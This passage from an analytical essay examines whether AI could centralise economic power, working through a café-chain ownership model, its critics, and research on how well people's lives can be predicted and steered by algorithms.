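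The three parties, headquarters and the two managers, split the money by a standard rule called the Shapley value. Each party's share is the average of what its arrival adds to the total, taken over all six orders in which the three could arrive. In two of the six, a manager arrives last and joins headquarters and the other manager. In one, she arrives when only headquarters is there. In the other three, she arrives before headquarters and can only work alone, because the model does not let the two managers team up without it.

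Let v be the value of a little more effort by her when she and headquarters have only her café to work with, and g its value when all three parties work together. Her reward for that effort is then:

If headquarters owns both cafés: g/3 + λv/6

If each manager owns her café: g/3 + v/6 + αv/2

The first term is the same in both lines. Central ownership gives her the larger reward if λ/6 is greater than 1/6 + α/2. Multiplying by six gives the condition:

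λ > 1 + 3α

Owning the cafés gives headquarters something to fall back on, so it always has at least as much reason to make an effort as when it doesn't own them. Above the threshold, therefore, everyone works harder under central ownership. The extra effort makes the business as a whole better off, because each party receives only part of what its effort earns and so does too little under either arrangement.

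Suppose an extra hour spent studying local tastes is worth £60 with headquarters' help and £12 without it, so that α is 0.2. If we leave out the common term, a manager who owns her café gets £16 (£10 plus £6), while a manager whose café belongs to headquarters gets £10 times λ. That is £15 if λ is 1.5, the same £16 if it is 1.6, and £18 if it is 1.8.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Central ownership can still be better when λ is below 1.6 if headquarters' own effort, such as building good software, matters much more than the managers' effort.

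### Knowledge that stays with the manager

In the calculation so far, headquarters could use a café as soon as it owned one. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig then add Hayek's point by assuming that each manager has local knowledge her café needs to earn anything. The result now depends on whether that knowledge is alienable, meaning that it can be separated from her and given to someone else. A recipe is alienable, but a feel for which regulars will put up with a price rise may not be.

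Suppose the knowledge is inalienable and headquarters owns both cafés. If headquarters works with only one manager, it can't use the other café without the person who knows how to run it. There is then no coordination gain, so the manager gets £10 instead of £10 times λ. If she owned her café, she would get £16, because she could still use her knowledge there alone. Headquarters' incentive is the same in both cases. Managers should therefore own their cafés however large λ is, which reverses the earlier result for businesses where coordination is valuable.

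In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's argument, AI makes knowledge alienable. They discuss "transformative" AI, which could do all the cognitive work that people do, but they point to signs of the change already. Software reads paper records into databases. Models learn from examples of skilled work that the workers could not fully explain, and they find patterns, such as signs of fraud, that nobody had noticed. A shopkeeper might once have been the only person who knew that a customer was loyal to peppermint ice cream, but Walmart's head office can now learn this from its till records. Once the knowledge can be transferred along with the café, headquarters can own both, and the threshold returns to 1 + 3α.

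### How much headquarters can process

Even if a head office received everything its managers know, it might be unable to process it all. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig therefore extend the model to N sites, of which headquarters can process only K. Headquarters gets the coordination gain at those K sites, while the managers at the other sites lose their fallback and get nothing in return.

With more sites, the bargaining weights change. A manager arrives before headquarters in half of all possible orders, however many sites there are, so her fallback keeps its weight of one half. The weight on joining headquarters before the team is complete rises from 1/6 with two sites to 9/22 with ten. When the sites are alike, adding up the managers' incentives gives:

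λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With α at 0.2, the thresholds are:

| Sites (N) | Sites headquarters can process (K) | λ must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 10 | about 1.24 |
| 10 | 5 | about 2.49 |
| 10 | 2 | about 6.22 |

This condition is also sufficient but not necessary. It shows how a better computer could change who should run a business even if the managers' knowledge stays the same. If λ is 2, a headquarters with ten sites meets the condition once it can process the information from seven of them. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to raise K, because models can now take in hundreds of pages or more at a time and look up what they need in much larger collections.

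The formula requires λ to be the same regardless of which sites headquarters combines, or how many. The paper describes this as a strong assumption. Two cafés in the same street have more to gain from sharing staff than two at opposite ends of the country, and the tenth site may add much less than the second.

### Cookies, Walmart and market shares

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find early evidence in retailing. In the 1980s, the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies built a system at headquarters and used it to tell each shop when to mix dough, which cookies to bake, whether to call in more staff and when to hand out free samples. The co-founder Debbi Fields described a manager's job as carrying out the plan. Walmart linked its stores to its head office by satellite from 1987 and could see sales of each product as they happened. By 1991, its computers generated orders for individual stores, while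 managers at head office chose what each store stocked.

They also report that retailers with fewer than 100 employees received more than half of American retail spending in 1982 and about a quarter in 2017. The four largest firms' share of retail sales rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. Across the private sector, the share of the top four firms in an industry has risen by 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s. Firms that invest more in information technology also tend to grow larger, mainly in sales rather than staff.

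The two retailers are good evidence that a head office can take over decisions with software far cruder than today's. The concentration figures are weaker evidence because they measure firms' shares of sales, not who makes the decisions. Sales could move from a family shop that leaves no decisions to its staff to a large chain that leaves many to its store managers. Mergers or cheap imports could also raise the big firms' share. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig do not estimate λ or α for any industry, and they leave it to later research to find out whether firms that adopt AI move decisions to the centre.

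They also concede several limits to the argument. In many situations, people still read faces and handle objects better than machines do. Systems trained on past cases can fail on rare cases, which in medicine may be the dangerous ones. Distance can also prevent central control, as with a Mars rover, which has to act on its own because a signal from Earth takes minutes to arrive. Laws may require a human pilot or doctor, and many people would want a human judge even if a machine judged better. Local decisions may also work better when conditions change faster than headquarters can react.

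Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect most of these exceptions to cover a shrinking share of the economy as AI improves. That seems plausible for skills and speed but less obvious for laws and preferences, which do not depend on what the machines can do. In the abstract of the published chapter, they write that AI "can shift" the best place for control, whereas in the September 2025 draft they wrote "shifts".

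### Knowledge can also move outwards

In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published comment on the paper, Goldfarb agrees that AI may centralise power in organisations but argues that it could also decentralise it. A café franchise already has a manual that tells the local manager what to do. The people at headquarters who understand marketing or supply chains often have the knowledge that is hard to write down. If AI can extract the manager's knowledge, it can extract theirs too. The owner of a single restaurant could then forecast demand and manage stock as well as a chain does, and might no longer need to belong to one.

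Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention this possibility, but they think decisions will still move to the centre where coordination matters enough. Their model cannot settle the question, because λ and α would both change. Better tools for the independent café owner would raise α, and an increase from 0.2 to 0.6 would raise the threshold for two cafés from 1.6 to 2.8.

Goldfarb also argues that AI gives individuals abilities that used to require a department. He cites an experiment in which people working alone with AI matched teams working without it on an innovation task. Access may also spread quickly. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, and by late 2024 about 40% of American adults under 65 were using generative AI. Goldfarb sees no specific reason why transformative AI should spread less widely. Widespread use doesn't give people control over the technology, though.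 A restaurant owner who uses a chatbot every day has a better tool, but the developer can still change the price or withdraw the service. Goldfarb responds that competition between several AI models, perhaps including open ones, would limit what any developer could do.

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as centralisation. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has predicted one-person companies worth a billion dollars. Goldfarb notes that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig treat this as a step towards centralisation, while he thinks it could equally be radical decentralisation. One person decides everything inside such a company, but whether power in the economy becomes more concentrated depends on how many of these companies there are and whom they replace.

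Goldfarb's other example is the online platform. Amazon's marketplace and Shopify, which provides software for online shops, offer small sellers tools for payments and logistics, while the sellers keep their own businesses. This calls into question the formula for many sites, in which Brynjolfsson and Hitzig assume that only a central owner gets the coordination gain unless everybody agrees. If a headquarters could instead coordinate whichever owner-managers had already signed up, each manager would share in the gain and keep her fallback. With ten sites, she would miss the gain only if she joined headquarters before any other manager, which happens in one order of arrival out of 110. With α at 0.2 and every site processed, the threshold would rise from 1.24 to 12.

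That number is no more realistic than the other, since it still uses a single λ for every combination of sites. But comparing the two shows how much the result depends on whether coordination requires ownership. Sellers on a platform are also not necessarily free of its owner's power, as Rahman's example of Amazon showed.

### Knowledge that does not exist beforehand

The model assumes that local knowledge exists before anyone transfers it. Davidson (2024), in *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence*, argues that much of the knowledge a planner needs does not exist in advance. He borrows an example from the economist Lynne Kiesling, who asks how much you would pay for a can of grapefruit sparkling water. Most people have no answer until they have to choose. At an airport, they might compare a can at $1.99 with a free drinking fountain. After walking five miles on a hot day,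 they might buy one for $1.49 without thinking about it. A computer cannot collect these valuations beforehand, because people form them when they decide whether to buy.

Davidson also explains why large firms can plan even if countries cannot. A firm can plan using prices from the outside markets where it buys and sells. General Motors built elaborate central controls in the early 1920s, but discovered during a downturn in 1924 that it had no reliable figures on sales of its own cars. It had to set up reports from dealers and buy data on new registrations. Following the economist Murray Rothbard, Davidson concludes that a firm that owned everything would lose its prices and with them its ability to calculate. If he is right, this limits how far centralisation can go, but even a firm several times the size of Walmart would still have outside prices to plan with.

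The Cosmos Institute essay, which answers Brynjolfsson and Hitzig by name, puts more weight on invention. Sony's market research found no demand for a tape player that could not record. Akio Morita, the company's co-founder, launched the Walkman in 1979 anyway, and people discovered they wanted one. The essay cites this as evidence that competition creates knowledge no database contains. The example is good evidence for letting rival firms try things, but poor evidence for leaving decisions to people lower down, because Morita was at the top of Sony and overruled the rest of the company.

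The same essay describes a bank manager who senses in a meeting that something is wrong with a borrower's story. A model might learn to spot similar signs, but only those that somebody had thought to record. The essay also argues that AI does badly at complicated social reasoning. One reader commented on the Cosmos Institute essay that predictions of this kind have not done well over the past decade.

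The reader's other point matters more for the claim about power. The objections may rule out a wholly planned economy, but not a society far more centralised than ours. Neither a human body nor an ant colony has a planner that directs every part, yet the body is much more centralised. Hayek's defenders are mostly answering people who want to replace the market, but a few firms could come to dominate an economy without replacing the market.

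At least one AI company, Thinking Machines, sides with Hayek. In a Wall Street Journal report quoted by DBx (2026) on the blog Cafe Hayek, the company says that gathering knowledge for a centralised intelligence runs into the same difficulty as central planning. DBx agrees, and thinks AI can no more replace markets than an abacus can.

### Who gains when AI works by itself

In a different model, the effect on people depends on how much AI can do without them. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) starts with firms where less knowledgeable people do routine work and pass the problems they cannot solve to more knowledgeable colleagues. Each person's time is limited, so expert help is scarce. Firms can then use computing power to create AI agents, which all have the same level of knowledge. Autonomous agents can do routine work and give advice, while non-autonomous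 agents can only give advice.

Autonomous AI mainly benefits the most knowledgeable people, who can apply their expertise through a cheap supply of machine workers instead of relying on human juniors. The least knowledgeable lose if the AI is only as good as a routine worker, because it competes with them for work and because experts turn to supervising machines instead of helping them. They gain if the AI is as good as an expert, because they can then get expert help cheaply. AI that can only advise tends to benefit them most, since it helps them without competing for their jobs. But total output is higher when AI is autonomous, so a government that restricted autonomy would reduce inequality but lose some output.

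Ide and Talamàs assume that every firm can use the same AI and that supply and demand set the price of computing, so no owner can ration it or charge more than the market price. Their results describe how AI could change pay and jobs even if nobody had power over the computers. If a few owners controlled the supply, they might take some of the gains that the model predicts for experts and routine workers.

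### From the model to the slogan

Brynjolfsson goes further than the model in an email quoted in Hot Air's *Could AI Undermine Hayek's Point About the Limits of Central Planning* (2026), warning that, on the present path, the risk of "extreme concentration" of economic and political power is very real. He may be right, but reaching that conclusion from the condition on λ requires several further steps.

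The condition identifies which ownership arrangement makes the business as a whole better off. It can't be used to predict who will get their way, because in the model the parties choose an arrangement together before they start. Suppose central ownership would cut a chain's total profit from £100,000 to £90,000 but raise headquarters' share from £40,000 to £60,000. Headquarters would want to force it through even though it would be inefficient. In another chain, central ownership might raise total profit, but managers who already owned their cafés might refuse to sell. Kasy's question about who sets the objective hardly arises in this model, because the parties choose the arrangement that produces the most to share.

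The model describes one source of power inside the firm. When a manager gives up her café and her knowledge, she also gives up her outside option, which is what she can fall back on if she leaves. Headquarters may then be able to make her open on Sundays when she would otherwise have refused, which is power in Dahl's sense. An efficient change can therefore leave her with less say, and whether it also leaves her poorer depends on what she was paid for the café. If headquarters can copy her knowledge from the till records, it may not have to pay her for that knowledge.

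Running a society is also very different from running every café in a chain. The model has no rival chains, no customers who might go elsewhere and no voters. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig base their link to politics on other research. Large firms can spend more on lobbying, and a 2014 study found that American policy follows the preferences of economic elites and organised interests more closely than those of average citizens. Firms whose AI systems answer questions and choose what people read may also influence public debate. If AI makes people's knowledge less valuable, they may study less and then take less part in politics, though Brynjolfsson and Hitzig call this an open question. They think the political outcome depends less on centralisation than on whether anyone can hold the powerful to account. Goldfarb doubts that the model supports conclusions about Hayek and socialism, although he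 says that political economy is not his main field.

The headquarters in the model, a café chain or a retailer, may well rent its computers from another firm. Suppose a chain has ten cafés, λ is 2 and α is 0.2. With a rented AI system, it can process all ten cafés and easily clears the threshold of 1.24. Without the system, it can process only two and falls short of the threshold, which is then 6.22. If only one supplier offers such a system, it could demand much of the gain from central ownership by threatening to cut the chain off. If several do, the chain can switch and will pay roughly the going rate. Either way, the chain decides what the managers do, while the supplier decides, at most, whether the chain can go on doing so and at what price. Both firms therefore have some control, and the one with the computers might have the less direct hold over the people in the cafés.

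These thresholds also assume that headquarters will make useful decisions about a café once it has processed the café's records. In the model, λ cannot fall below 1, but a real chain that forecast its customers badly could process the records of all ten cafés and leave them all worse off.

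## Tests of how well people and societies can be predicted

A head office gains from its cafés' records only if they help it forecast, and the five-step argument likewise assumes that records about a society help to predict it. Researchers can test this assumption by holding back outcomes they already know and asking other people to predict them from earlier records. The best-known test of this kind used data on about 4,000 American families.

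### Grades, evictions and lost jobs

The Fragile Families study has followed children born in large American cities around 2000. Interviewers questioned mothers, fathers, teachers and eventually the children, and visited their homes to test vocabulary and observe the neighbourhood. By the time the children were nine, the study had 12,942 variables on 4,242 families. In 2017, before releasing the next round of data, the organisers ran a competition to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's grades and "grit", whether the family had faced eviction or material hardship, and whether the main carer had lost a job or joined a training scheme. Competitors got the outcomes for half of the families, and the organisers withheld the rest to score the predictions.

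Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, compared the entries of 160 teams using R²:

R² = 1 − (the model's squared errors, added up) / (the squared errors from guessing the average for everyone, added up)

A model that does no better than guessing the average scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. The baseline was a simple model with four variables: the mother's ethnicity, marital status and education at the child's birth, and an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it. It did only slightly worse than the winners and beat many of the teams. By then, researchers had published more than 750 articles based on the same data.

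An R² of 0.2 is of little use for predicting one child's outcome. The model's squared errors are on average a fifth smaller than those from guessing the average, so its typical error is only about a tenth smaller (the square root of 0.8 is 0.89). If guessing the average gave a typical error of 0.7 points on a four-point grade scale, the model's would be about 0.63.

The same score is more useful when applied to a population. Suppose a school district wants to find the tenth of its pupils who will get the lowest grades. If predicted and actual grades both follow bell curves, about 29 of every 100 pupils whom the model puts in the bottom tenth will belong there, compared with 10 if the district chose pupils at random. The district would reach nearly three times as many struggling pupils for the same money, although about 71 of every 100 pupils on its list would be there by mistake.

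The scores for yes-or-no outcomes are harder to interpret. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* notes that 21% of carers in the training data had lost a job but only 6% of families had faced eviction, so the same R² means something different for each.

Sara McLanahan, one of the organisers, thought the scores were low either because luck plays a major role in people's lives or because social scientists' theories leave out important variables (Princeton SPIA, 2020). Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) looked for an explanation in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* by interviewing 40 of the families, including many whose children had done much better or worse than the best model predicted.

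They found examples of both. A boy they call Charles attended an online school and usually worked upstairs, where his parents could see him. In the one term the study measured, he worked in the basement and often played video games. The model had predicted an average grade of 3.15, and he reported 1.75. Another child, Hennessey, had said in the survey at age nine that she was "not very close" to her mother, the worst answer available. A child with a cool relationship could have given the same answer, but Hennessey and her mother fought physically, and her mother sometimes called the police.

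Lundberg and colleagues divide a model's expected squared error into two parts. The first is how much outcomes vary among people whose records are identical, which no algorithm can reduce. The second is the gap between the model's prediction and the true average for those people, which better methods and more cases can narrow. Recording more facts about each person reduces the first part but makes the second harder to reduce. Even if all 12,942 variables were yes-or-no questions, there would be far more possible sets of answers than people who have ever lived, so the data would almost never include two people with matching records for a model to learn from.

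### Whole countries

A few thousand families may have been too few. In *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (2023), Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues used Denmark's registers, which record the jobs, incomes, addresses and hospital diagnoses of about six million people. They turned each person's records from 2008 to 2015 into a sequence of coded events and trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, to fill in hidden events. The model, life2vec, then predicted which of 2.3 million people aged 35 to 55 would die in the following four years.

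Life2vec scored 78.8% on a measure of accuracy that gives deaths and survivals equal weight, so a model that predicts survival for everyone scores 50%. A baseline that used only age and sex scored 55.5%. An older type of neural network scored 77.8% on the same sequences, so the transformer added little. Most of the improvement over the baseline came from detailed records and a reasonably flexible model.

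The 78.8% figure is easy to misread. If 100 out of 10,000 people will die, and a model is right about 79% of them and 79% of the survivors, it will flag 79 people who die and about 2,080 who do not. Fewer than 4% of the people it flags as likely to die will do so. An insurer could still use the list, because the flagged people would die at nearly 14 times the rate of the others. Insurers in Denmark are not allowed to do this, because the national statistics office forbids anyone to use life2vec for decisions about individuals.

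A Dutch competition tested such methods against simpler ones. As Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026), in *Births are difficult to predict*, describe, 147 researchers tried to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023, using data up to 2020. All of them could use a survey that asked about health, values, relationships and plans for children, with known outcomes for 1,382 people. A smaller group also worked with government registers covering nearly six million people. The organisers scored entries by F1, which combines precision (the share of the people a model names who did have a child) with recall (the share of new parents whom it names):

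F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| | Registers | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| People who had a child | 15% | 22% |
| Best model's precision | 55% | 91% |
| Best model's recall | 64% | 66% |
| Best model's F1 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| F1 of a baseline using age, sex, partner, education and existing children | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Estimated highest possible F1 | 0.88 to 0.96 | 0.86 to 0.94 |

The best models in both groups combined many decision trees, a well-established method. A transformer in the style of life2vec and a language model adapted to the registers both scored 0.57. The register model barely improved when trained on more than about 100,000 people, although it had data on four million. The five best register models all missed the same 21% of new parents.

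The two columns are not directly comparable, because births were more common in the survey sample. After Sivak and colleagues adjusted for this, the best survey model scored between 0.63 and 0.68, which was still no worse than the register model. Its main advantage was a question about whether and when people wanted a child. A baseline using only the answer to that question scored 0.64 on the survey sample, and most of the survey models scored no higher. This is evidence against the idea that official records can reveal people's plans without their help. People can refuse to answer such a question, or lie, once they know what the answer is for, much as the Tuscans stalled over the tax survey of 1427.

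Sivak and colleagues estimated the highest possible score by simulating people whose chance of having a child depended only on their age, whether they had a partner, what they intended, and luck. Luck determined how quickly a couple conceived, whether the pregnancy ended in a live birth and whether contraception failed. Even a model with complete information about everything except luck could not score 1. The real models scored well below the estimated maximum, so better information could still help. The competitors submitted their entries in 2024, and a newer model might do better. They also had no medical records from the registers. A pharmacy or a search engine may hold more useful data than a tax office, though probably about pregnancies already under way.

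Language models have made more progress at predicting only the next event in a person's life. *LifeSentence* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) adapted one to the written-out life histories of about 65,000 people in a German survey. Given a life history up to a random point, the model predicted the next recorded event, such as a marriage, a new job or a diagnosis. It was right 61.6% of the time, compared with 58.2% for the best older method. When it also had to predict the person's age at the event, it was right 35.3% of the time, compared with 15.0%.

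The gain in timing is large, but the task includes some easy cases, such as predicting that someone who has started military service will finish it. The model also did better with populations than with individuals. Across the whole sample, the ages at which it predicted people would marry, have children and die closely followed the real pattern. When a person's next event was death, the model predicted it 29.8% of the time, and in the remaining cases it nearly always predicted a diagnosis.

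*Using Text-Based Life Trajectories from Swedish Register Data to Predict Residential Mobility* (2025) turns official records into text in a similar way and finds that this helps with inconsistent coding. This may make old registers easier to use, even when the outcome is still hard to predict.

Some outcomes are easier to predict. *Large language models predict cognition and education* uses essays by people born in Britain in 1958 and finds that the models predict cognitive ability and education about as well as, or better than, genetic data or expert assessments do. These outcomes may be easier to predict because they depend less on a single bad month than an eviction does. Education in Britain has changed a great deal since those children were at school, so the result may not hold for children today.

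### Experiments, surveys and world events

In a laboratory, a person usually has a clear task and a few buttons to choose from. Binz and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, adapted a language model to the results of 160 psychology experiments, in which more than 60,000 people had made over 10 million choices. The model, Centaur, predicts a participant's next choice from the instructions and everything the participant has done so far. In nearly all of the experiments, it predicted the choices of participants who were not in its training data more accurately than psychologists' specialised models did. It also predicted choices well in some tasks that the researchers had altered.

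Centaur is given each real choice a person makes before it predicts the next one, an advantage that forecasters of whole lives lack. Namazova and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, accept that it predicts well but find that its behaviour differs systematically from people's when it has to produce the choices itself. A firm that tracks its users' clicks all day has a similar advantage, but a government planning a pension reform has to predict how people will respond before it can observe their choices.

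Some researchers use language models to stand in for survey respondents. Park and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, gave a model the transcripts of two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans, then asked it to answer a long-running social survey as each of them would. The model matched their answers 85% as well as they matched their own when they retook the survey two weeks later.

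A larger set of tests had weaker results. In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (2025), Peng and colleagues ran 19 studies in which people and their simulated "twins" answered the same questions. The twins were about 75% accurate, but so were simulated people built only from demographic facts. When most people give similar answers, a model can score well without much information about any individual. The correlation between the twins' answers and the real ones was only about 0.2, which corresponds to an R² of at most 0.04.

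AI systems have improved quickly at forecasting public events. ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses questions about events that have not happened yet, so no model can have read the answers. It measures accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. In October 2025, the institute reported that superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, scored 0.081 and the best language model scored 0.101. It extrapolated that models would catch up in late 2026. Even then, they would only match the best human forecasters, who are often wrong about events several years away.

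Prediction has therefore improved beyond its old limits for short-range questions, choices among a few options and public events. There is much less evidence of such improvement in predicting what will happen to a particular person over several years.

### When perfect records would not be enough

Prediction can fail even if more recording fills every gap, including Charles's basement and Hennessey's survey answer. Small errors are one reason. In 1961, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz restarted a computer simulation of the weather after rounding 0.506127 to 0.506. The new run soon looked nothing like the old one. Mathematicians call systems that magnify small differences in this way chaotic.

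Suppose the town's bank knows the state of local trade to one part in a million, and the error doubles every week. After ten weeks the error is about one part in a thousand, and after twenty it is as large as the quantity the bank is trying to predict. Measuring a thousand times more accurately would extend the forecast by only ten weeks. Nobody knows whether a town's trade behaves like this, and even chaotic systems can have stable averages. For example, a forecaster can predict that July will be warmer than January without being able to predict whether it will rain on a given day in July.

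A second difficulty is that some processes may have no shortcut, so the only way to predict the result is to compute every step. Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software entrepreneur, calls this computational irreducibility and discusses it at length in *A New Kind of Science* (2002). One of his examples, Rule 30, starts with a row of squares that are all white except for one black square. The color of each square in the next row depends on the three squares directly above, above left and above right. The new square is black if only the above-left square is black, or if the above-left square is white and at least one of the other two is black. The rule is simple, but the pattern it produces looks random, and nobody has found a way to work out the middle square of the millionth row without computing the rows before it. We can use a formula to calculate when a falling coin will land without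 tracing every inch of its fall. Rule 30 seems to have no such formula, although nobody has proved this.

If a society were like Rule 30, a perfect forecast would need a simulation that ran through every step faster than people did. Only the owner of an enormous computer could attempt this, so the difficulty would do little to ease worries about concentrated power. In practice, forecasters rarely need every detail. A bank may want to know how many shops will close next year without needing to know which ones. *Computational Irreducibility and the Predictability of Complex Physical Systems* (Israeli and Goldenfeld, 2004) showed that some patterns like Rule 30's become predictable when an observer groups their squares into blocks and ignores the fine detail.

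### Forecasts that people react to

People, unlike the weather, can hear a forecast and change their plans. *The Predictability of Social Events*, by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani (1954), showed that this does not necessarily make public forecasts of human behaviour impossible.

Suppose 100 shopkeepers are deciding whether to take a stall at a Sunday market, which pays less when it is crowded. The bank publishes a forecast, F, of the number of stalls, and the shopkeepers respond so that the actual number, A, is:

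A = 80 − 0.6F

If the bank forecasts 80, only 32 shopkeepers come. If it forecasts 32, about 61 do. But if it forecasts 50, then 50 come, because 0.6 times 50 is 30 and 80 minus 30 is 50. The bank has allowed for the reaction to its forecast, so the forecast comes true even though everyone has heard it.

Grunberg and Modigliani proved that at least one forecast will come true even after people react to it, if the outcome has an upper and a lower limit and never jumps as the forecast changes. On a graph of the actual number against the forecast, an unbroken line between those limits must cross the diagonal where the two are equal. The proof doesn't help a forecaster who doesn't know how people will react. There may also be no such forecast if everyone changes their behaviour at the same point. If a group of 50 or more shopkeepers all come when the forecast is below 50 and all stay away when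 it is 50 or more, no forecast will come true.

Sometimes conflicting forecasts can each come true if people believe them. If a trusted analyst announces that the town's bank will fail, depositors may withdraw their money and make it fail. They may leave their money in if she says the bank is sound, and it survives. She would be right either way, and anyone who checked only her accuracy would miss that she had chosen the outcome. Such forecasts matter more to the claim about power than forecasts that defeat themselves.

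Forecasters can keep a prediction secret so that the public doesn't react to it, but acting on the prediction can still change the outcome. For example, if a lender refuses a shop a loan because a model predicts the shop will fail, the shop may fail for lack of money.

### What a weak forecast can still do

Power often does not require knowing what each person will do, so the low scores in these competitions are limited reassurance. Suppose a lender has 100,000 applicants who each want £1,000, and 10,000 of them would repay nothing. Its model sorts them about as well as the school district could sort pupils with an R² of 0.2. If the lender refuses the 10,000 with the worst scores, it turns away 2,900 people who would have defaulted and saves £2.9 million, compared with £1 million if it refused the same number at random. It also unfairly turns away 7,100 people who would have repaid. The lender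 loses the interest on their loans but may still gain substantially overall.

A weak predictive model is useful only to someone who can spread its mistakes over many cases. A shopkeeper deciding whether to give one customer credit would get almost nothing from it. Weak prediction therefore favours large organisations over small ones. Harari misses this when he talks of "hacking" individual humans.

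An organisation may not need predictions about individuals. Since 2012, Wisconsin has given its schools a score for each middle-school pupil's risk of dropping out. Perdomo and colleagues (2023) found in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* that the scores ranked pupils accurately. The system might have raised graduation rates by a few per cent, but the data were also consistent with no benefit. They argue that the state could direct help just as efficiently by looking only at pupils' schools and districts, because the risk of dropping out differs so much between them.

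*On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (2023) points out that even an accurate prediction of a pupil's results helps the pupil only if somebody acts on it, for example by providing a tutor or financial support. In Dahl's terms, the state may have had no power over whether pupils left school, even though it could forecast which ones would.

An inaccurate forecast can still have a large effect if institutions act on it. Credit ratings misled investors before 2008, and several governments have used inaccurate scores to judge people claiming benefits.

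*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan, 2023) makes the most thorough case against using machine learning to predict something about a person's future and then making a decision about that person based on the prediction. The predictions may be inaccurate, and developers may also choose to predict the wrong thing because it is easier to measure. For instance, a tool used by child-protection staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, estimates whether the authorities will remove a child from home, not whether the child is in danger. The people a system is used on may differ from those in its training data, or may learn to game it. Errors may harm some groups more than others, and technical adjustments may not fix this. Letting people contest decisions properly costs money, which reduces the savings that justified the system. The paper concludes that a promise of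 accuracy is not enough to make these systems legitimate, and that developers should have to show why a system deserves to be used.

Defenders can reply that human judges and loan officers predict badly too. Lundberg and colleagues cite an estimate that replacing judges' bail decisions with a model could cut the number of people jailed before trial by 40% with no increase in crime. If that is right, using a mediocre forecast could spare many people a worse decision. This is a good reason not to reject every score that falls well short of certainty, though it does not answer Wang and colleagues' question about who should have to justify the system.

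Competition should in principle punish organisations that use bad scores, since a rival could lend to the good customers they refuse. But a bank that refuses a shopkeeper a loan never finds out whether she would have repaid it. Its repayment records cover only the people it accepted, so it can wrongly refuse people like her for years without seeing the mistake.

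## Experiments on steering people through rankings, feeds and chatbots

A bank can change what shopkeepers do even if its forecasts are bad, so researchers testing whether firms can steer people have to measure how much people's behaviour changes when a firm alters its system. This quantity is called performative power. Experiments on search results, social media feeds and chatbots have found large effects on what people click and much smaller lasting effects on what they believe.

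### A measure of steering

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a firm's performative power, P, as:

P = sup_{f ∈ F} (1/|U|) Σ_{u ∈ U} E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

U is the set of people who deal with the firm, and |U| is their number. For each person u, z(u) is the current behaviour of interest, such as the hours a shop opens. F is the set of changes the firm could make to its algorithm, and z_f(u) is what the person would do after a change f. The function "dist" measures how far apart the two behaviours are, and E averages over chance. The sum divided by |U| is therefore the average change in behaviour that f would cause, and "sup" gives the largest such average across all the changes in F.

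Suppose the town's bank could rewrite its scoring rule in three ways, and 100 shopkeepers would respond by changing their weekly opening hours. The numbers are invented:

| New rule | Response | Average change per shop |
|---|---|---|
| Reward Sunday opening | 40 shops open 5 hours longer | 2 hours |
| Reward late closing | 30 shops open 10 hours longer | 3 hours |
| Reward standard hours | 20 shops open 5 hours longer, 20 open 5 hours less | 2 hours |

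The bank's performative power over opening hours is 3 hours a week, even if it never adopts the late-closing rule. The standard-hours rule counts for 2 hours although the town's total doesn't change, because the distance counts increases and decreases alike. When the behaviour is a yes or no and everyone who responds moves the same way, the average change from one rule equals Dahl's M. Like Dahl's measure, performative power offers no way to compare hours with votes.

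Hardt and colleagues designed the concept of performative power for competition regulators, who usually begin by defining a market and calculating each firm's share of it. That is hard for a video service that deals with viewers, creators and advertisers at once and has many idle accounts. Measuring performative power requires only an estimate of what people would do if the algorithm changed. An experiment on any one change gives a lower bound on this power, because the firm may have a stronger option that nobody tested. For the same reason, finding no effect shows only that the tested change did nothing.

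### Learning and steering

A firm can profit from a predictive model by learning what people already do or by steering what they do. For example, a video service can learn which channels each viewer likes, or it can steer creators by rewarding them for making all their videos alike, so that their audiences are easier to forecast.

Suppose a firm replaces its old model with a new one. The new model's eventual loss, meaning its total error or cost, has two parts:

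eventual loss = loss on people's present behaviour + change in that loss once people react

Learning reduces the first part, and steering works on the second. Hardt and colleagues prove a limit on what steering can add:

loss from learning alone ≤ lowest loss with steering + 4LP

L is the most that the firm's loss can change when a person's behaviour changes by one unit. Any available model moves people by at most P, on average, from what they do now, so the behaviours that two models produce differ by at most 2P. A given model's loss therefore differs by at most 2LP between those behaviours. The proof applies this bound twice, once to the model that learning selects and once to the best model with steering, for a total of 4LP.

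In the bank's case, P is 3 hours. If moving a shop's opening by an hour changes the bank's loss by at most £2, steering can save the bank at most £24 per shop a week (4 × 2 × 3) compared with learning alone. The true saving might be far smaller. If P were zero, the bank would gain nothing from trying to steer, much as a farmer in a large market gains nothing from trying to set the price of wheat.

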